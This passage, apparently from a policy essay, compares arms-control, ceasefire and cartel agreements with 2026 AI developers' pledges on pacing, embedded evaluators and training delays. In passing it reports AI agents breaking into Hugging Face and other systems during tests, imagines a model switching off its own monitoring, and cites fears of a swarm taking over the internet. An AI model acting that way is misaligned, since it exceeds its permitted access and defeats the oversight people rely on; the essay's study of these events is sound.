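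John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement and the harassment ended. At the next review, an American admiral found the Soviets eager to restore confidence.

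SALT I, SALT II and the ABM, INF and New START treaties have all ended, but the U.S. and Russian navies still held a review in 2021, after the pandemic prevented one in 2020, according to the U.S. Navy. But a wider, high-level channel between the two armed forces stopped working in autumn 2021, and the governments agreed to restore it only in February 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

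The US-Soviet naval agreement lasted partly because it requires little of either side. It does not limit the number of ships or their weapons, so a new missile can't make it obsolete. Captains can also see a breach as it happens, and the officers who run the reviews have to send their own crews to sea under the rules. A former American delegate thought the Soviet Navy also wanted to keep the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

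The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. A book review published by Air University notes that incidents fell sharply after 1972, but that the agreement covered only the high seas. In 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships in disputed waters off Crimea. The Naval Historical Foundation (2018) cites a count of more than 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* argues that the agreement changed the form of the naval contest without easing tension. That may be right, but having fewer collisions was still an improvement.

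The United States signed a vaguer maritime agreement with China in 1998, with similar regular meetings. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and in 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the survey ship *Impeccable*. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, mainly blame China's opposition to American surveillance rather than the agreement's missing detail, because other rules already covered ships' conduct. China regarded surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile and illegal, and harassed American ships and aircraft to discourage it. By 1972, in contrast, the Soviet Navy was doing similar surveillance, so both superpowers wanted protection for it. They also feared escalation and were improving relations generally. Regular meetings seem to work much better when both sides carry out the activity that the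 rules protect.

### Evidence from ceasefires

Case histories cannot show whether a commission keeps the peace or is just present while peace lasts. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003) tested this on ceasefires between states using hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a ceasefire will end at a given moment if it has lasted until then. The method compares that risk between ceasefires with and without a particular feature, such as a commission, and can include ceasefires that have not ended.

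Small differences in the yearly risk of collapse add up. A ceasefire with a 10% chance of failing each year will probably fail within seven years. If a commission cuts that risk to 5%, the ceasefire will probably last more than 13 years.

Fortna studied about 50 ceasefires in international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. Stronger agreements lasted longer, even after she controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was, the belligerents' relative strength and other conditions that affect the chance of renewed war. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by third parties, peacekeepers and joint commissions all affected how long peace held. She argues that such measures work by making an attack less attractive, reducing uncertainty about the other side's intentions, and keeping accidents from escalating. A demilitarised zone helps in all three ways, because troops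 have farther to go before they can attack and patrols are less likely to collide.

Fortna argues in *Peace Time* that states usually invest more in keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep, rather than signing strong agreements only where peace was likely anyway. If so, strong agreements are signed where peace is least likely to last, and a simple comparison with weaker agreements would understate their effect.

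Her answer is convincing about the conditions she could measure but weaker on the belligerents' private willingness to keep the peace, which may explain why they accept a commission as well as why they stop fighting. It is hard to say how much each measure contributes, because she has about 50 cases and several measures often appear together. A ceasefire is also easier to police than a limit on weapons, because everyone can hear artillery fire. Her results are still the best evidence that terms matter in themselves, but they support joint commissions more directly for ceasefires than for arms treaties.

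### What the parties knew when they signed

In her book, Vaynman asks instead when rivals sign agreements at all. She argues that they sign more readily when each has become less sure what the other wants. A government confident that its rival will cheat refuses to sign, while one confident that its rival will cooperate can rely on informal restraint and avoid the cost of monitoring. Political upheaval in the rival country can weaken either belief.

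Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to a government if its rival complies and −9 if the rival secretly cheats. Inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 1, but they also lower the agreement's value by 1 in either case. With inspections, the agreement is therefore worth 3 if the rival complies and −2 if it cheats.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Value without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
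|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 2.5 | Restraint without inspections |
| 50% | −2.5 | 0.5 | Agreement with inspections |
| 90% | −7.7 | −1.5 | No agreement |

Vaynman calls the move from the bottom row to the middle one "risking". A suspicious government takes a chance on cooperation, but only with intrusive monitoring. She calls the move away from the top row "hedging". A government that used to rely on informal restraint now wants a written agreement, usually with only a light exchange of information.

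The INF Treaty looks like a case of risking. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued in a meeting with him about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal. In December, the two leaders signed the treaty, which included on-site inspections.

Vaynman's theory is about signing agreements, but it also suggests why they may not last. Rivals that sign when politics is unsettled may later become confident again that the other side is hostile, and the agreement then has to survive in worse conditions. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, well before the dispute over the 9M729 missile began.

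For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos coded the terms of 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. She argues that states choose these terms to suit the problem they expect. If they do not know how the benefits will turn out, they limit the agreement's duration and renegotiate when they know more. If they expect temporary shocks, they add an escape clause, which lets a party suspend some obligations without leaving. For lasting changes, they add a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave. About half of the agreements had no procedure for settling disputes, largely, she argues, because they did not need one.

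The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 illustrates her point about duration. Some countries without nuclear weapons did not want to give them up forever before they knew how the treaty would work. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

A fixed term gives a doubtful party a reason to sign and to wait for the end date instead of cheating. But the parties must then renew the agreement on schedule, whatever else is happening. New START came up for replacement during the war in Ukraine, and the United States and Russia did not replace it.

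### What cartels add

Companies that fix prices have to solve many of the same problems in secret. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades.

Cheating ended some cartels, but more often they ended because members failed to keep out new competitors or to adjust the deal when the market changed. For example, a cartel that divides sales by last decade's market shares will frustrate a member that has since built a better factory. Cartels that had a way to renegotiate such terms survived longer.

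*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) reports a hazard analysis of about 80 international cartels that authorities had caught. Cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when sales departed from the agreed shares, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheating. Retaliation may have been a result of trouble in the cartel rather than its cause, and cartels that were never caught may behave differently. Still, the finding fits models in which punishing every suspected breach destroys agreements that members want to keep.

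Joseph Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), which draws on European Commission cases, describes how such compensation worked. Members of the lysine and citric acid cartels of the 1990s agreed on sales quotas and regularly reported their sales. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. This made up for the lost sales without a price war or any need to prove bad intent. A firm could avoid having to buy by understating its sales, so some cartels checked the reports against trade statistics or had auditors examine them.

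Restraint agreements between states rarely include anything like this, although a country that has gained from a breach could give up something else in return. The Soviets did so in a small way in 1976, when they held back submarines until they had finished dismantling the old launchers.

Firms differ from states in other ways that affect how long their agreements last. They operate under governments that can break up an agreement or enforce it. Before the Second World War, German courts enforced cartel contracts. Today most countries prohibit cartels, so members avoid written terms, cannot sue each other, and know that the first to confess may escape punishment. Antitrust law can also apply to pledges between AI companies. Firms can go bankrupt or merge, and a new competitor can appear much faster than a new great power.

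Outsiders can cause trouble for treaties too, as China did for the INF Treaty. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, if a country not bound by the treaty's limits built ships that threatened a party, that party could exceed its own limits after telling the others why and by how much. The others could then build in proportion. Such an escape clause lets an agreement adjust when an outsider arms, but each party judges the threat for itself, so it can also use the clause as an excuse to exceed its limits.

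### Leaving lawfully

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows exit on fairly narrow grounds. Under Article 54, a party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty doesn't mention exit, Article 56 usually bars it, and requires at least 12 months' notice where exit is allowed.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A party can't rely on a change that its own breach caused. Hungary also made this argument in its dispute over the Danube dams, and the International Court of Justice rejected it. None of these articles applies to a political pledge or a promise between companies.

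If exit is easy, a party can threaten to leave to extract concessions, and the party that needs the agreement least has the most to gain from doing so. In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The following year the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in return for a freeze on its nuclear programme.

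If exit is hard, a party that no longer wants the agreement may stay and cheat. It does better to leave openly when

πP > G + L,

where π is the chance that its rival catches it cheating and P is the penalty for that, beyond losing the agreement. G is what it gains by arming while the rival still holds back, and L is what it loses by waiting out the notice period. If P is 10, G is 3 and L is 2, the party leaves openly only if the chance of getting caught is above 50%. With no notice period, L is zero and the figure falls to 30%.

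An exit clause does little to prevent cheating if cheating is easy to hide or carries little penalty when discovered. Russia could have lawfully left the INF Treaty on six months' notice, but that would have put the blame on Moscow and freed the United States to deploy new missiles. A secret programme offered Russia years of advantage before that happened. Making exit even easier would probably not have changed Russia's choice, though better monitoring after 2001 might have.

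Notice also protects the party that stays. Its length should depend on how quickly the departing party could gain a dangerous lead. Two years was reasonable for battleships, which took longer than that to build, and Japan's notice in 1934 gave the other naval powers time to negotiate a new treaty. For a weapon that a country could deploy in weeks, much shorter notice would be enough if the rival could respond as fast. People proposing an AI agreement also have to decide how much notice to require.

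A party that suspects cheating also needs a way to respond short of leaving the agreement. In 1985 Reagan decided to keep observing the SALT limits as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint, while making "appropriate and proportionate responses" to their violations (Poindexter, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1986). Weinberger proposed keeping two old missile submarines in dry dock instead of dismantling them, putting more warheads on some land-based missiles, and encoding American test data. The Los Angeles Times' *Retaliation for Soviet SALT II Breaches Urged* (1986) reported that all three steps would have violated SALT II. The treaty offered no lawful way to respond in proportion. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association warned that Moscow could use the proposed steps as an excuse to add warheads much faster than Washington could.

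Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, recommend writing such responses into the agreement because withdrawal, the usual punishment, ends everything the agreement still provides, including information. Despite Russian violations of the Open Skies Treaty, the United States kept learning about Russian forces from the treaty's observation flights until it withdrew in 2020. Egel and Vaynman say that the SS-25 and the coded test data did not lead to SALT II's collapse. That seems too optimistic, because Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986.

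Their main example of a built-in response is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the other parties could restore United Nations sanctions if Iran broke its terms, without leaving the deal themselves. Britain, France and Germany used this power in 2025. The United States had left the deal seven years earlier and Iran had long exceeded its limits, so the sanctions punished Iran but could no longer preserve the deal. The mechanism would also be hard for two equal rivals to copy, since it relied on the Security Council to impose the penalty. They could instead list in advance which limits each may suspend, and for how long, while a commission examines a complaint.

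## What AI developers have pledged, and which words are open to dispute

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement commits rival AI developers to limit what they build. They have no consultative commission, shared definitions or withdrawal clause. Instead, there are public statements by company heads, a one-page accord signed at the White House, and several steps that companies have taken alone. Most of these are not restraint agreements in the sense used here, because the companies have not promised restraint on condition that their rivals show it too. The closest parallel is probably the 1991 presidential pledges on short-range nuclear weapons, although those presidents at least named the weapons they would withdraw.

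### What "pacing" asks for

The current round of pledges began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

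Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He also argued that every developer should act as if the incident had been its own. Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed break-ins by their models, and Google did so six days after the essay, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

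Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators.

Amodei wrote that companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but he gave no rate. Suppose a company's models took eight months to double in capability last year, take four months now, and would take three if the company went as fast as it could. The company can say it is pacing because it is going slower than it could, but a rival can answer that the company's progress has doubled in speed and that real pacing would move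 the doubling time back towards eight months.

The example is close to the facts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise. Amodei had warned that progress "will still seem fast", and without an agreed starting rate nobody can tell whether the promise was kept.

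His rivals' replies were friendly and short. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that day, according to plaintiffs who later sued all four companies.

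Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei asked for a different kind of restraint. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so a company could withhold every new capability from the public and still have the same accident.

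### Access like an employee's

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators "employee-like access". Suppose an evaluator hears that a model tried to switch off its own monitoring. The promise could mean that she can search the company's internal messages, pull the transcripts and question the engineers without asking permission. It could also mean that she has the access of a new member of one safety team, who sees that team's work and has to ask for anything else. Real employees can have either kind of access. They also sign confidentiality agreements, so a company could argue that an evaluator with employee-like access has the same duty to keep quiet.

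The main dispute so far has been over what evaluators may publish. In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". As recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

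Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators now control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said that it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

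METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had already seen how much such details matter when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

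Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the industry on his blog thezvi, concluded that the promise of employee-like access had not been entirely kept in practice. He thinks the companies mean well but have intellectual property to hide. The anonymous reports are hard to assess, but Anthropic's reply supports part of his conclusion, because a right to approve a new evaluator's report is hard to reconcile with the words "without editorial control".

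The companies' fear is reasonable, and much like the fear of inspectors that Coe and Vaynman described in arms control. AI developers have one advantage over governments, because their inspector need not work for the rival. But an evaluator who moves from one developer to the next poses much of the same risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with one executive each from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

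The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" would make its own assessment, and a committee of the board would oversee everything. None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop models or how capable a model it may train.

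It is unclear how firm the promise is. Hindustan Times described some of the measures as things companies "should" do. In the accord, the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", but the same sentence also states what they "believe". A company that fell behind could call the accord a shared view of good practice, while its critics could call it a commitment.

The accord covers companies that are "training and deploying frontier models", where "frontier models" usually means the most capable models of the day. Suppose a company trains a very strong model and uses it only for its own research for five months. A strict reader would say the accord applies from the first day of training, while a looser reader would say the company has not deployed anything until it has customers. If a company releases a model that matches what its best competitor sold half a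 year earlier, it could fairly say that this is no longer a frontier model, even if the model is more dangerous than anything that existed when the accord was signed.

The word "independent" is just as open to dispute. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A company that picks and pays its own assessor can call the arrangement independent because companies hire their financial auditors similarly. But financial auditors work to common accounting standards, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. A rival could reasonably insist that an assessor is independent only if the company can neither choose it nor stop it from publishing.

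On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. The dates are still an improvement because outsiders can check whether the companies meet them, as with the tariff cuts in the Geneva trade truce, if the companies announce whom they have hired.

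### Delays and pauses

On 30 November, Anthropic announced the most specific restraint so far. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not ready by January. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

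Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled how much it would postpone dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, December 2026). Both judgments can be right, because a company can lose six weeks against its competitors while the industry as a whole loses much less, since the company's own researchers keep working and its rivals don't stop. If the forecasters are right,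 only about one day in twenty of Anthropic's delay, or slightly more, gives everyone else extra time. The estimate leaves out whatever the safety work achieves, which may be the better reason for the delay.

Rivals would also have trouble checking such a delay. Anthropic measured it against its own unpublished schedule, and an outsider cannot tell a run held back for safety from one that was late for other reasons. There is no sign that Anthropic misrepresented its plans, and an embedded evaluator with access to them could confirm the delay. But if companies came to owe each other six-week delays, each would have a reason to schedule its runs early and then postpone them.

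Anthropic has also paused the "general release" of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that the company had continued to release models in the months before. A rival could read the pledge to mean that no customer would get a new model, but Anthropic could give a few hundred approved businesses access to one and correctly say that this was not a general release.

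OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed the pause in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI statement also published on 30 November. They did not say how long the pause lasted, which models it covered, or whether it was connected with the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI halted on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

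The word "pause" is ambiguous. A company could stop its largest training run for three weeks, keep experimenting on smaller models, and call this a pause. A rival that had agreed to pause might think the word ruled out all work on stronger models. In the essay that announced the delay and the hold on releases, Amodei also wrote that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent because by pausing he meant a general halt. Two companies that promised each other a "pause" would have to agree on what it covered.

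### Two proposals on one day

Both 30 November statements propose common rules, but they differ on who would decide them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on using AI to build its successors. Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, and shared standards that developers would have to meet before passing each new level of capability.

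OpenAI's proposal names nobody to verify compliance and no consequence for a company that falls short, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and Brockman conceded that interpreting the standards would require "some degree of judgment". In a post printed in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Two companies would disagree over those details. If the test for going further is whether people can still monitor a model, one company may settle for reading the model's written reasoning, while another asks for proof that the reasoning isn't misleading.

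Both companies also promised to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Each company judges for itself whether its condition has been met. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong.

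Comparing two waiting periods shows how much companies' willingness to wait depends on their rivals. Amodei proposes a law that would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary wait, which it calls an experiment, is 14 days. The gap makes sense if a company falls behind only when it waits alone. It also suggests roughly how much of the restraint Anthropic wants is possible without a mutual agreement.

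### The testing deal that lapsed

Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a firmer commitment. Their lawyers worked on a legally binding contract to look for weaknesses and hidden risks in each other's models. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean summary of reporting by The Information, describes the terms. Each company would have had access to the other's commercially available models through the usual API, and neither would have kept the other's data. The two had already tested each other's models in a similar way in summer 2025 and published the weaknesses they found.

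The outcome of the talks is uncertain. One person familiar with them told The Information that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the deal before the Hugging Face attack. Both companies declined to comment to The Information. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relying on a podcast's summary, that the deal reached the contract stage and the companies then abandoned it "for unknown reasons".

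Ehsan suggests lawyers may have stopped the deal. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, and could use the answers it collects to train a cheaper copy. Also, if a company released a model despite a competitor's written warning and the model did harm, the warning would be damaging evidence against the company. Musk, who proposed a similar scheme at a conference in September, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". He meant this as an argument for testing, since a company would hesitate to ignore a warning, but the same liability gives companies a reason not to ask for one.

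The secrecy explanation is weaker than it looks, because under the reported terms the companies would have tested models that rivals could already buy access to, and would have kept no data. Liability seems a more plausible obstacle, though nobody has confirmed it. The contract's safety benefit would also have been limited, because it left out unreleased models, including the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

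### What became of earlier promises

AI companies have made promises about competition and safety for years, and several of those promises have since changed. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause, and in its November 2026 statement it said AI developers "must continue to compete commercially". An outsider might argue that a safety-minded rival is now close enough to AGI for the clause to apply. OpenAI could answer that the rival's values are wrong or that AGI is still far off, and nothing in the charter lets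 anyone overrule it.

The term "AGI" also caused trouble in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest investor. Their early agreements excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use and let OpenAI's board decide when it had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to The Information, a later agreement between the companies instead tied AGI to the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI might meet one test years before the other. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. Rival developers could also name someone to decide whether a disputed term applies.

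Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set numbered levels of safeguards, with stronger safeguards for stronger models. The company promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without the full definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the new text lacked. Anthropic had published the change in a marked-up document but did not mention it in its main version history.

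Anthropic rewrote its promise, whereas the Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty without changing its text. Treaty partners have to agree to an amendment, but a company that has promised something only to the public can change the text whenever it likes. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up its commitment to hold back training on its own if its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Seven months later Amodei called for pacing, and in November Anthropic delayed a training run, although it no longer had a standing promise to do so. A rival deciding whether to hold back would probably want such a promise as well as the restraint Anthropic showed in this case.

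Some policies explicitly allow exceptions based on a rival's conduct. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, but said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

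Such clauses resemble the one in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 that let a party exceed its limits if an outsider armed. Companies that adopt them are being open about the pressure they face, but applying the clauses depends on what each company believes its rivals are doing in private. Suppose company A hears that company B has released a risky model with weak filters, and relaxes its own. B's filters were in fact strong, but B had not made them public. B then sees A relaxing its filters and has grounds to do the same. If B does, both companies will be less safe because A was wrong about B's filters, even though neither has broken its own policy.

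In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public record matched eight promises made to the Biden administration starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also get zero. But undisclosed compliance does little to help a rival decide whether to trust a pledge.

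### Why precise terms are legally risky

American competition law gives AI companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not forbid a company to slow down by itself, even if a rival sees this and does the same. A plaintiff must show an agreement, and so would try to prove that each company agreed to slow down on the condition that the other did too.

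Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

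On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making paid subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and three times their losses, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They had no leaked emails or inside witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they built the case almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

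The plaintiffs argue that the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the engineers could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. That precedent would make a pact to slow AI harder to defend. It matters less if the companies never made such a pact, and three approving replies to an essay are weak evidence that they agreed to anything specific.

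OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its safety work, which Lehane compared to the way airlines help each other on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The comparison works for sharing news of a dangerous flaw but less well for pacing, since airlines that share accident reports don't agree to buy new aircraft more slowly. The three companies' talks appear to concern safety cooperation rather than a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption is reportedly now part of the annual defence bill and, as reported, does not cover limits on development.

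Suppose two developers both want to wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research. To make the limit reliable, their staff should meet, define "new model", agree when the 60 days begin and arrange to check each other. But each of these steps creates a record of competitors agreeing on how fast to improve their products, which could raise antitrust concerns. Their lawyers would find it safer for one chief executive to write that companies should take "adequate time" and for the other to say that he agrees. The companies would then have made no promise to each other, and neither would know what the other meant.

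This leaves the companies with some of the worst features of both written and unwritten restraint. Schelling thought unwritten restraint needs crude limits. "Pacing" is unwritten but not crude, and Amodei has rejected the crude version, a halt. A written text could be more exact, but companies without legal protection have reason to avoid one, and they have ended up in court even with vague wording.

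A law could solve much of this, because companies can obey the same statute without making an agreement with each other. This may be partly why Amodei asked for legislation in November, though he also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Is pacing a cartel?

Some critics say that the leading companies are using safety as a cover to protect their position. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers to entry, which "sure sounds like moat digging". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed slowing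 down. If everyone slows by the same amount, whoever is in front stays there. Critics can also point to Amodei's own essay, where he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Ehsan raises a subtler version of the charge. Two dominant developers that certify each other's models could lead every customer to expect their approval. Smaller companies would then struggle to pay for it, even if the tests did little for safety.

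The companies have a fair answer to the simplest charge, that they are acting like a cartel. Cartels usually operate in secret, while Amodei made his proposal in public and has since asked for testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block his own products. He also opposes any federal law that would weaken companies' liability for harm or stop states from going further in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for less demanding rules. Anthropic also says that holding back models has caused "costly delays". Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, which suggests investors were not alarmed, but one day's price is weak evidence of what the delay cost.

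The companies also show little sign yet of restricting output, the defining feature of a cartel. They have kept releasing models, and METR's estimate suggests that at least one of them has sped up. The worry about barriers to entry is harder to dismiss, because it depends on standards that the companies have not yet written. If the six signatories of the White House accord set the tests themselves, at a level only large companies can afford to meet, Ferguson's suspicion will look more justified.

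The companies' strongest defence to *Buist* is probably that each acted alone and owes the others nothing. A developer deciding whether to hold back its next model would also have to take that defence seriously.

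## Measuring and keeping a limit on AI progress

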